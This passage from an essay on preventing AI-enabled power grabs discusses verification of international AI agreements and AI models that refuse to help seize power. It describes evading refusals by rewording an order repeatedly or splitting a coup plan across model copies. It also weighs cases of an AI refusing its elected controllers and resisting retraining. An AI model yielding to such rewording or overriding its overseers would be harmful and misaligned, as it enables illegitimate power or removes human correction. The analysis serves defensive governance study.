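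In a related 2025 proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They also warn that the system would need safeguards to keep it from being used to concentrate power.

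Very capable AI could undermine much of this. Scher and Thiergart list the new threats it would create among the core difficulties. They also suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for future ones because it would require solving much of the general problem of making AI do what people intend. A superintelligence might also find a flaw in the chips' security that no human inspector knew about. Most of the methods need years of development, so a superintelligence might be built before they are ready.

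Even perfect verification would only let other states know that a controller was breaking the rules. They could respond only if they still had the means to bargain or retaliate, which a central system with decisive power might already have taken away.

### Models that refuse to help seize power

Even if no outsider can stop the controllers, the model itself might refuse to help them. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The aim is to make rulers depend on the AI's cooperation, as Hume's emperor depended on his guards. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly.

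However, copies of a model differ from guards in ways that controllers could exploit. A minister planning a coup could ask one copy for army officers' home addresses, another for a rota that moved loyal troops to the capital and a third for a draft emergency decree. Each request might have an innocent purpose, and copies that did not share information could not connect the three.

The minister could also practise by rewording an order until the model stopped refusing it. If each rewording had an independent 0.5% chance of working, a thousand attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. A colonel who heard the same proposal a thousand times would remember it and might report it, but a new copy of the model starts with no memory of earlier attempts. Once the minister had found a wording that worked, it would probably work on most other copies too.

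Independent monitors could solve both problems by searching the record of instructions for suspicious combinations and repeated attempts. The three-of-five lock could stop the controllers from retraining the model until it obeyed. Refusal is therefore most useful alongside the other checks, and outsiders would still have to verify that the model had no secret exception for one person.

Critics object that a system able to refuse its controllers holds the power itself, even though nobody elected it and voters can't remove it. Suppose an elected president orders the system to stop an armed uprising. The system mistakenly concludes that the president is staging a coup and refuses to act. If the army no longer has enough soldiers to stop the uprising without the system, that mistake may determine who governs the country.

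Defenders can reply that refusing an order is different from giving one. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd does not take control of the country, and the president can look for somebody else to carry out the order. Anthropic's constitution reflects this distinction. Claude can decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down.

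The reply works only while somebody else can do the job. Once a country depends entirely on one system, just threatening to refuse could force its government to give in. As with switching the system off, the remedy is to keep backups that could take over, which means giving up some centralisation.

It also matters who can overrule a refusal. If the controllers can do it alone, the refusal may only delay them. If nobody can, the system becomes a power that people cannot correct, even if its intentions are good. The three-of-five rule would let the system refuse the president but require it to accept retraining that three key-holders approved. The key-holders could still be wrong or corrupt, but none of them could make the final decision alone.
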